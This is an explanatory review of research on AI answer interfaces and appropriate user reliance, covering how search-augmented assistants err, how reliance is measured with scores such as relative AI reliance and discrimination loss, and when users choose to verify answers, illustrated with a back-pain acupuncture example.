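# Designing AI interfaces that help users judge when to rely on them

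## Trust, reliance and the errors users must catch

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in written prose, and search engines now do much the same. Google often puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the links on its results page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the feature reaches more than 2 billion users by Google's count. About 32% of US adults have used chatbots for health information, according to a poll cited in *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The answers are usually right but sometimes wrong, so users must decide each time whether to accept one, check it or ignore it. Interface features such as the answer's position, links and wording, and any warning beside it, affect that decision. Designers who want users to decide well aim for appropriate reliance, the researchers' term for accepting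 the tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Suppose a woman with a sore lower back asks an assistant whether acupuncture would help. A few seconds later, she gets four fluent paragraphs that amount to a yes, with links after most sentences.

A user's trust in an AI tool is an attitude, the expectation that it will serve her well. The tool's trustworthiness is how far it deserves that trust for a particular task, and it may deserve more on capital cities than on medical evidence. Reliance is behavior. If she books a course of treatment because of the tool's answer, she has relied on it, whatever she feels about AI.

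Whether she was right to do so depends on something the screen does not show her, namely whether the answer is correct. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, lay out the four possibilities in a two-by-two table. Applied to the back-pain case, it looks like this:

| | She accepts the answer | She rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
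| The answer is right | Appropriate reliance: she books a treatment that helps | Underreliance: she passes up a treatment that would have helped |
| The answer is wrong | Overreliance: she pays for a treatment that does nothing for her | Appropriate reliance: she looks elsewhere |

Verification means checking an answer against something other than itself. It is a way to reach the right cell rather than a separate cell, and it takes time.

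Researchers compute several scores from these cells, and the choice of score matters. If a tool is right nine times in ten and a user accepts everything, nine in ten decisions will be correct, but the user has shown no discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, raise this objection to studies that count only how often people agree with an AI. They are also wary of trust questionnaires, since a person may distrust a tool but have to rely on it, or may trust it highly because it tends to agree with them.

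The table simplifies by treating an answer as wholly right or wholly wrong. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected contained a median of 12 separate factual claims, so the woman with the sore back may well get an answer with eleven correct claims and one wrong one.

### Origins in research on automation

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people work with automated systems and described three ways it goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring a system properly. Disuse is neglecting a system that could help, often because of repeated false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who will have to work with the result.

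*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) advises designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", because people can trust automation too much as well as too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, trusted automatic controllers too little and lost the benefit of them by rejecting them.

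They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust, they argued, guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability also matter. They distinguished trustworthy automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, whose abilities and limits people can judge. They suggested that a simpler, less capable system might be the better choice if people could tell when to use it. The same trade-off applies to AI assistants, which are among the most complex consumer products. Unlike a ship's crew, who watch one system for hours, the woman with back pain has to judge a single answer in a field she may know nothing about.

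### How an assistant with web search produces an answer

The sequence is short:

1. The language model, the program that generates the text, either starts a search or answers from what it absorbed in training.
2. If it searches, it writes one or more queries. A search engine returns a list of results, each with a title and a snippet of text.
3. The model may open some of the pages, and may search again.
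4. It generates the answer from the question, the retrieved text and its training.
5. It attaches citations, usually as links.

AI Overviews follow a similar pattern, with a custom version of Google's Gemini model working alongside the company's ranking system.

A model can go wrong before it opens any page. Liu and colleagues asked ten models 4,097 questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 13.5% of the questions, while others searched nearly every time. When a model answered incorrectly, the researchers reran the question with the correct page supplied. If the model then answered correctly, they used the log of its original attempt to identify where it had failed. On average across the models, 34.5% of failures came from not searching and 37.6% from searching but missing the right page.

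Errors can also come from a poor source, such as a page from a clinic that sells acupuncture, or advice that doctors have since revised. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, studied questions for which the web holds both old and new versions of a fact. The main problem for the two strongest systems they tested was that conflicting pages misled them even when they had found the evidence. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the questions differed. A single official page settles a question about a council service, whereas many pages offer competing answers to one about a sports record. The ten models in *CIVI* also included weaker ones.

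Sometimes the source is good and the model misreads it, or barely reads it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, with a link to PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Across the whole test, the model answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of cases. In a follow-up with seven model set-ups and a fixed set of search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions could explain part of that gap, but in a more direct test, giving one model, gemma-4-31b, the right page reduced the number of outdated sports claims it endorsed from 14 of 50 to none.

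A subtler kind of misreading is misattribution, where two people say different things and the summary attributes both statements to both of them. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that this was the most common error in a close check of 90 news summaries.

Another error is the unsupported addition, a statement that appears in none of the sources. Nine of those 90 summaries contained at least one invented claim. Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview that contained the claim that Coachella festival tickets were on sale at a particular vendor, which none of its cited pages mentioned. In the back-pain answer, the number of sessions might be an unsupported addition. Such a statement can still be true, but the links give no reason to believe it.

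Finally, the user's question may contain the mistake. Someone who asks how many sessions of acupuncture it takes to repair a damaged disc has assumed that acupuncture repairs discs. A yes-or-no question whose correct answer is no is a mild version of the same problem. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) measured its effect on Chinese AI summaries, using a set of questions in which health was the largest topic. Among answers that took a side, the summaries were right more than 82% of the time when the correct answer was yes and less than 60% when it was no. The gap may be a different size for Google or ChatGPT, but the woman's question has exactly this form.

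### How often assistants err

Error rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Two tests reported in the press show the range. The AI company Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches on behalf of the *New York Times*, using SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions, and the Miami Herald reported the results. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study by the start-up Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four assistants. The table compares both tests' findings with those of the academic tests.

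| Source | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and colleagues | Facts that changed after the model's training | 93.5% right (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Miami Herald, on Oumi's test | SimpleQA, answered by AI Overviews | 91% right in February 2026, up from 85% the October before |
| Liu and colleagues | Public services, multiple choice | 78% right for the best model, 93% for people |
| Hu and colleagues | Hard questions on fast-changing facts | 70% right for the best model |
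| The Straits Times, on Forum AI's test | Elections | Nearly 36% of answers had at least one factual error |

There are reasons to discount the low scores somewhat. Hu and colleagues drew many of their questions from a collection whose writers had reworked each one until leading models failed it. Liu and colleagues offered eight options, several of which could be correct, and gave no credit for a partly correct choice. Their human score comes from five volunteers with unlimited time. Forum AI graded answers with its own AI model. Newer models have also come out since most of these tests and probably do better. The 2026 evidence suggests that models get roughly one in eleven to fifteen short factual questions wrong, and do a good deal worse on contested or fast-moving subjects. The good scores depend heavily on search. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered only 23.3% of the open questions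 about changed facts.

Xu and colleagues measured how often the pages cited in AI Overviews support the answer. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims, used another model to compare each claim with the sources, and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. The sources failed to support 11.0% of the claims: no cited page mentioned 7.0%, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the sources disagreed with one another on 1.4%. These figures don't measure whether the claims are true. They are also probably too high, because the researchers could not read the social media and video pages that many summaries cite. If those pages supported every claim marked unsupported in those summaries, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8%, but only 74 of the summaries were about health.

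### Why wrong answers pass for right ones

None of the five steps above makes a bad answer look bad. The model writes equally smooth sentences whether it draws on a current page, an old snippet or no page at all. Passi and colleagues note that users tend to treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. An assistant can produce long, fluent answers quickly whether or not they are right.

In the research behind *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five assistants every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were generally correct, and the wrong ones came in the same confident tone, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings by TRT Haber. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026.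 On 4 August Gemini answered 12,210, which users could not have recognised as wrong from the number alone. It had subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August, so its answer still included the arrivals of 1 August.

The same assistants could be right one day and wrong the next. On some days, several correctly said that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European title, but on other days they said 2022. Lee and See's review of automation studies found that people can learn to work around a fault that is always the same. Experience is less helpful when an error comes and goes, because users have no consistent fault to learn.

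The presence of a link does not distinguish good answers from bad ones either, since the outdated PayPal answer also had one. But opening the link can help users catch mistakes. Walters and colleagues found that 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers.

Whether people click to check an answer depends partly on what they gain from it, and they gain less as tools improve. If a check takes two minutes and always catches an error, a user who checks every answer from a tool that is right 85% of the time spends about 13 minutes for each error found. At 91% accuracy it is 22 minutes, and at 99% more than three hours. Three hours is far too long for film trivia but perhaps not for the dose of a drug, because the value of a check depends on how much harm the mistake would do as well as how likely it is.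 In both cases, though, people notice that most checks find no error.

In older experiments on automation that Lee and See review, people with several other tasks did poorly at catching the failures of a highly reliable system, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. The lapses persisted when researchers tested experienced pilots and made faults infrequent. Lee and See mention a more charitable explanation than complacency, that people weigh the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. People may even strike the best balance available, in which case a sensible monitoring habit would still miss some errors.

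Checking answers may also be taking more effort. The Decoder reports that in Oumi's test, the linked pages failed to confirm 37% of the correct AI Overviews in October and 56% in February. Google says the study has "serious holes". If the figures are roughly right, a user who opened every link in February might reasonably have rejected some correct answers for lack of confirmation.

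## How appropriate reliance is measured

Researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, so they can tell whether the AI changed it. Suppose a woman with back pain accepts a wrong answer from an AI tool. She may have given up a sound opinion because of the tool, or she may have already believed the same thing. Her final decision is the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell them apart without her first answer.

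Psychologists first used this two-stage experiment, which they call the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people. The judge is the person who decides. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical current version. Participants read a profile of someone, predicted one of two outcomes for that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction and explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read the explanation. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

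### Switching and holding firm

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out how different researchers label them. The older approach ignores the first answer. It therefore counts anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice as overreliant, even someone who had made the same mistake unaided. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out the cases in which the user and the AI agreed from the start, and compute two scores from the rest:

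Relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switches to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance = cases in which the user keeps her right answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

A user who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and a user who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. Someone who follows it at random 70% of the time scores about 0.7 and 0.3. To reliably get a total above 1, a user needs some ability to tell good advice from bad.

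In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw only the AI's verdict scored 29.6% on relative AI reliance and 71.9% on relative self-reliance, a total barely above 100%. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched about 30% of the time if it was right and 28% if it was wrong. The high self-reliance score therefore mostly reflects reluctance to switch, although the researchers took it as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict, discriminated better but still weakly, switching 39% of the time when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong.

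Many questions have a number for an answer, and there people often move part of the way toward the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a woman guesses that a course of acupuncture takes 4 sessions, reads 12 in the AI's answer and settles on 10, she has moved 6 sessions toward an answer that was 8 away, so the weight of advice is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals her first guess, and it doesn't account for whether 12 is correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) groups it with the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the AI's. Both measure how much people rely on a tool, but researchers have to compute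 them separately for good and bad advice to learn whether that reliance was appropriate.

### A worked example with 100 questions

Neither of Schemmer and colleagues' scores measures how many decisions are right, because that depends on how often each kind of case comes up. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, a user would get 40 right alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each question has many possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one does not reveal the right one. When the user rejects the AI's answer, she falls back on her own, which is right 40% of the time.

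If a user accepts all 100 of an AI's answers and 80 are correct, she gets 80 right. If a general warning that AI can make mistakes then leads her to reject 30% of the answers, right and wrong at the same rate, she accepts 70, of which 56 are right. She gets 12 of the other 30 right herself, so her total falls to 68.

Suppose the interface replaces the warning with a cue that appears more often beside wrong answers, such as a mark on claims that no source supports, and she now rejects 5% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. She keeps 76 right answers and gets about 6 of the 16 she rejects right on her own, for a total of about 82.

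The warning cuts the number of wrong answers she accepts from 20 to 14, but it also leads her to reject 24 right ones. It would still look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. Since she rejects answers at random, the warning can help only if she is right more than 80% of the time when she does something else instead. She isn't right that often when she guesses, but she might be if she checked an official page.

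Schemmer and colleagues give a general condition for beating the AI alone. In this example the user is right and the AI wrong in 8 cases (40% of 20), and the reverse holds in 48 (60% of 80). She comes out ahead only if

relative self-reliance × 8 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 48

The left side is 2.4 and the right side is 14.4 with the warning, compared with 4.8 and 2.4 with the cue. A percentage point of relative AI reliance counts six times as much here as a point of relative self-reliance, and this ratio rises as the AI improves.

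Catching errors helps more on yes-or-no questions, because a user who rejects a wrong answer automatically gets the right one. The same cue would then give 88 right answers, while the warning would give only 62. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show that if an AI is right 90% of the time on such questions, a user who accepts fewer than 80% of its answers cannot beat it, however well she chooses which to reject. They also show that luck can easily distort the results of a short test. If an AI gets seven of ten questions right and a user accepts seven of its answers at random, she has an 18% chance of outscoring it.

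### Relying too often and relying in the wrong places

The warning and the cue both make the user reject more answers, yet one does harm and the other helps. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to measure the difference. They compare real participants with a rational decision-maker, an imaginary person who sees the case, the user's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better bet. The method uses four scores:

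- R₀, the rational baseline, is the better of two blanket policies: always follow the AI, or always follow the user's first answer.
- R, the rational benchmark, is what the rational decision-maker scores by choosing case by case.
- Rₘ is the best score she could get if she had to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real participants did.
- B is what the participants actually scored.

The difference Δ = R − R₀ is the most that combining the user and the AI can add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

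Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ Δ

One way to measure reliance separates two kinds of loss. The first comes from accepting too many or too few of the AI's answers, and the second from accepting the wrong ones at a given acceptance rate. This rate covers only cases in which the user and the AI disagree, because when they agree, nobody can tell whose answer the user followed.

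In the 100-question example, R₀ is 80. If each question contains enough information for a perfect reasoner to tell who is right, R is 88, because at least one of the two has the right answer 88 times, so Δ is 8. The table also assumes that when both are wrong, they give different wrong answers.

| | Accepts everything | General warning | Cue on doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 14 | 8 |
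| Right answers rejected | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 70% | 95% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Final answers right | 80 | 68 | 82.4 |
| Reliance loss | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 2.45 | 0.7 |

The user who accepts everything loses only by relying too often. With the warning, she relies on the AI at almost exactly a sensible rate, but she chooses poorly which answers to reject and ends up worse off. The split between the two kinds of loss depends on the assumption about shared mistakes. If the user and the AI always made the same mistake when both were wrong, the losses with the warning would be 1.1 and 1.4, though the total would still be 2.5.

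Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from an American law school entrance test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not helped, and Bansal's team suspected overreliance. Participants did accept the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from poor discrimination, so persuading people to trust the AI less would have made almost no difference.

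In another, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake reviews that R barely exceeded R₀. No interface could have made the pair much better than the AI alone. This limit may be common. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

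The benchmark is harder to calculate for real tasks than for made-up ones. When every case is a different text, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on cases just like it. Scoring the rational decision-maker on the data already in hand gives her the benefit of hindsight and makes R too high, while grouping similar cases makes it too low. Guo and colleagues used the high estimate and found that their conclusions also held with the low one. The framework also allows only two choices, the user's first answer or the AI's. This is a more serious limit for everyday search, where the woman with back pain can also open a medical site and find a third answer.

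An experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows why the distinction matters for design. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When these two assessments agreed, participants followed the AI more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Participants got no better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often tends to raise accuracy, even without better judgment about when to do so, so measuring accuracy alone could have made the display look useful. In a real product, agreement might be a sign that the AI is right, in which case the same display could help.

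### One stage or two

Few people write down their own answer before they search. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes four arrangements: advice shown with the question, after a first answer, on request, or after a delay. An AI Overview is close to the first, since it appears with the search results. The two-stage experiment uses the second, and having to answer first may change what people do. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who had already thought about each review, may have switched so seldom because they clung to their first answer.

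Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed an image-labeling experiment by Tejeda and colleagues that compared answering before seeing the AI's advice with seeing the advice at once. People who answered first followed the AI less often, which brought them closer to the ideal rate, but their final answers were less accurate. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested and similarly found that answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. Both results suggest that the two-stage design makes people follow the AI less without making them better at judging when to follow it. If so, its scores probably underestimate how readily people accept an answer that is already on the screen.

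A one-stage test avoids this problem and can still show how often people accept right and wrong answers, which is enough to measure discrimination. But it can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. To address this, researchers can have a separate group answer without the AI, which gives an average for comparison but not any particular person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest using such data to model what each user would have answered without the AI.

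### Trust ratings in place of behavior

Questionnaires are cheaper than either design, but they are a poor guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed it, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the system, so an interface that got more people to check the evidence might score lower on self-reported reliance.

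In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw highlighted words switched to correct advice more often than the group that did not, but the two groups rated their trust almost the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. Across all participants, those with more trust were slightly more likely to accept correct advice and slightly less likely to resist wrong advice. Trust was therefore linked to accepting advice in general rather than to telling good advice from bad.

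*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) lists other experiments in which people's attitudes toward AI did not match their reliance on it. Radiologists rated the same advice less favorably when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not change their accuracy or their reliance on the advice. In another experiment, trust stayed level while reliance rose as the task became more complex and uncertain. Companies can still use ratings to learn whether people like a tool and expect to use it again.

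### When half the answers are wrong

Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right on 86% of reviews, but they picked each participant's 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. They did this because a random 16 would have included only about two errors, far too few to estimate how people respond to wrong advice.

In the first experiment of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right a more realistic 92.5% of the time. For half of the 160 pairs, the AI's verdict appeared immediately, and for the other half, participants could ask for it. Overall accuracy was about the same under both arrangements. When the AI was right, people did slightly better if its verdict appeared immediately. When it was wrong, they seemed to do better if they had to ask,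 but the difference could have been chance. The AI was wrong on only six pairs per participant under each arrangement, which Kokje and colleagues say may have been too few to detect an effect.

A high error rate solves that problem but creates another, because people adjust how much they rely on an AI to how accurate it is. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching study in which participants did this even though nobody had told them the AI's accuracy. Someone who keeps getting bad advice will probably become more suspicious than a user of AI Overviews, who meets an error on perhaps one in eleven simple factual questions. This second problem is smaller in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, where participants received no feedback after two practice reviews and may not have noticed how often the AI was wrong.

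The AI's error rate also changes how a given pattern of behavior affects accuracy. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict got about 54% of the reviews right in the end, a little better than the AI's artificial 50%. If they had behaved the same way with a natural sample, on which the AI was right 86% of the time, they would have got about 65% right, by the same arithmetic as in the 100-question example. Their caution, which looked harmless in the laboratory, would have left them 21 points worse off than if they had accepted every verdict.

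Experiments in which half the AI's answers are wrong are still useful if they report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. A designer can use these two rates, but not a single accuracy figure, to recalculate the result for a tool's real error rate, as long as people behave in roughly the same way with that tool.

### What researchers actually measure

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behavior, and found 22 that met their criteria. Ten used the older approach, which leaves out the first answer, and ten used the one from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a third approach, which compares the odds that an AI leads people into mistakes with the odds that they resist it.

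The choice of scores was just as mixed. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Researchers who don't measure underreliance could easily mistake the harmful warning in the 100-question example for an improvement. Overreliance also has no fixed formula. Raees and Papangelis define it in their appendix as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. That formula doesn't count someone as overreliant if their first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it.

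Twenty of the 22 studies used a design with two or more stages, and four used a one-stage design, with some studies using both. In 20 studies the participants were lay people or online workers, often doing tasks that had little to do with their lives or expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI. Most of the 22 studies measured single sessions, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes after weeks of use. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the field as a whole probably measures reliance less carefully than these studies do.

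Measures of appropriate reliance come mostly from tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong and the user either accepts or rejects it. A chatbot's written answers rarely fit this pattern. A woman with back pain may believe most of an answer, doubt the number of sessions it recommends, and book a first appointment anyway. None of the standard scores can record this partial reliance.

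## How people decide whether to check an answer

The woman with back pain has to decide whether the assistant's answer is worth checking before she accepts or rejects it. Information foraging theory, which Pirolli and Card set out in 1999, likens people looking for information to animals looking for food, which keep searching as long as what they are likely to find justifies the time and effort. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) applies this idea to AI answers and suggests that whether people check depends on the value of checking, the time and effort it takes, and the stakes.

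Chatbots change how people search for information. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an older account of searching as "berrypicking", in which people gather small pieces from many documents and revise their question as they go. A chatbot does the gathering and produces finished prose. Someone who picks through ten pages about acupuncture will probably notice if the pages disagree, but someone who reads a summary of them may have to make a separate effort to find out.

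### When a check is worth the trouble

A check pays if

chance of error × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a course of acupuncture costs $400 and does nothing for the woman if the assistant's answer is wrong. The answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is, fifteen minutes on medical websites would reveal the error 60% of the time. Checking would therefore save her an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × $400, or $24. If she values her time at $20 an hour, those fifteen minutes are worth $5, so she should check.

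Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of error is greater than the cost of checking divided by the product of the loss from an error and the chance that the check works. The table shows how much this threshold moves when one factor changes.

| Change to the example | Checking pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| A link opens at the relevant passage, so the check takes 2 minutes | 0.3% |
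| The links lead mostly to acupuncture clinics, so the check reveals only 10% of errors | 12.5% |
| She plans to book a single $60 session before deciding on the rest | 13.9% |

Designers have the most control over how much effort a check takes and how likely it is to succeed, because they choose which sources to link to and where the links lead. They can make errors less likely by having the tool search before it answers. The loss from a wrong answer usually depends on the user's situation, although an assistant could reduce it by suggesting a small first step, such as the single session.

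The woman doesn't know any of these numbers, so she acts on guesses, and an interface can change her guesses without changing the numbers themselves. Fluent prose may make her underestimate the chance of error, while a mark beside the weakest claim could make her guess more accurate.

The formula also leaves out the harm a check can do. Suppose that 5% of the time, checking a right answer leads her to a misleading page and she gives up a treatment that would have been worth $300 to her after its cost. The expected harm is 0.90 × 0.05 × $300, or $13.50, which cuts the value of the check from $24 to $10.50, still more than $5. At 10%, the expected harm is $27, and she would do better not to check even if checking were free. Better tools make this problem worse because more of the answers she checks are already right, so a check is less likely to catch an error and more likely to make her doubt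 a right answer.

### Some people always check and others never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people did when checking was easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. An answer from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 appeared beside each question. Three of these answers were right and three were wrong. A button opened Google's results without an AI summary, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they visited. Participants earned 10 pence for each correct answer on top of their pay.

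Of the 199 participants, 82 visited non-AI websites on every question, 63 never did, and only 54 did so on some questions but not others. Other chatbots and AI summaries were less popular, and 59% of participants never opened one. Only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited came from the chatbot's own links.

The bonus can't explain this much checking. Half the answers were wrong, so even a check that always led to the right answer would have earned 5 pence on average, or about 14 seconds' pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. The people who checked every answer may have wanted to be right for its own sake, or they may have done what they thought the researchers expected, since every question came with a search button.

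Participants were no more likely to visit an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their trust in chatbots was a much better predictor of whether they would visit one. With the other measures held equal, a person whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about one-fifteenth the odds of visiting an ordinary website on a given question, compared with a person of average trust. People with high trust were also less likely to consult other AI tools and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The differences between people that the survey didn't explain were larger than those associated with trust.

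Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the person rather than the answer. That fits their data, but people may still consider the stakes. All six questions carried the same bonus and took similar effort to check, and the wrong answers looked much like the right ones, so someone who perfectly weighed the effort of checking against its benefits might well have made the same choice six times. The experiment can't show whether the 63 people who never visited an ordinary site would also have trusted a chatbot about the dose of a drug.

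Participants also described their habits in their own words. The researchers counted 115 who said they checked under certain conditions, 33 who said they always checked and 51 who didn't mention checking. There were about twice as many conditional checkers as participants whose visits to ordinary sites varied from question to question. Some conditional checkers may have used other AI tools on questions where they didn't visit ordinary sites, and people may also overestimate how selective they are.

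### Whether checking helped

The table shows what went with higher or lower accuracy in the experiment, after Yazan and colleagues accounted for the other measures.

| Participants who… | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| had more trust in chatbots | More accurate | Less accurate |
| felt familiar with the topic | More accurate | Less accurate |
| thought the question was hard for a chatbot | Less accurate | More accurate |
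| knew more AI terms | No clear difference | More accurate |
| visited more AI sources | More accurate | No clear difference |
| visited more ordinary websites | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Across all answers, visits to other AI sources predicted accuracy, but visits to ordinary websites did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool could be a good strategy, but their follow-up analysis gives reason for doubt. People who consulted more AI sources overall were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more. The link could therefore reflect the kind of person who uses several AI tools rather than any benefit from using them. The link was also clear only when the chatbot was right, so there is little evidence that a second AI helped people catch errors.

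Ordinary websites may have done poorly largely because of the choice of questions. Yazan and colleagues picked topics on which online sources conflict, and for each wrong answer they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. A participant who searched briefly was therefore quite likely to find a page that supported the chatbot's wrong answer. In the formula, this means the chance that a check would reveal the error was unusually low. Checking might work much better on a question that an official page settles.

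These correlations have other limits. Yazan and colleagues intended their trust scale to measure the general attitude people brought to the experiment, but participants filled it in at the end. Someone who had just checked six answers and found three wrong might well report less trust, in which case the checking caused the distrust. The ratings of how hard a question was for the chatbot have the same problem, because participants gave them after answering. Everyone had access to web search, so the experiment can't show how much that access reduced overreliance. Most people who started the survey dropped out after the introduction, which the researchers attributed to the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

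Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's style. About half the participants used a warm version that opened each answer with "Amazing question!", included emojis and closed with a friendly offer to continue. The odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one, but the effect on participants' accuracy was not statistically significant. These findings are compatible because each question had four options, and some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

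The result may simply mean that warmth makes people agree with a chatbot somewhat more often, whether or not its answer is right. The paper treats it as a sign that warmth is most influential when the chatbot is wrong, but the evidence for that is thin. The estimated effect on agreement was nearly the same for right answers (0.66 on the statistical model's scale) as for wrong ones (0.72), though the first narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and the second narrowly passed it.

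### What people write back to chatbots

Experiments like this one pay people to answer questions they didn't choose, but Biswas and Lin studied real conversations. They took 489,283 exchanges, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public datasets. One contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity chose to share, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to have recorded. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it.

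In 31.9% of those answers, the chatbot appealed to an authority, such as research, experts or an official report. Only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a person who reviewed about 20 of the answers flagged by the software found that only two-thirds appealed to an authority. Applying that rate to all the flagged answers would lower the figure to about 21%, still about 16 times the share with a web address.

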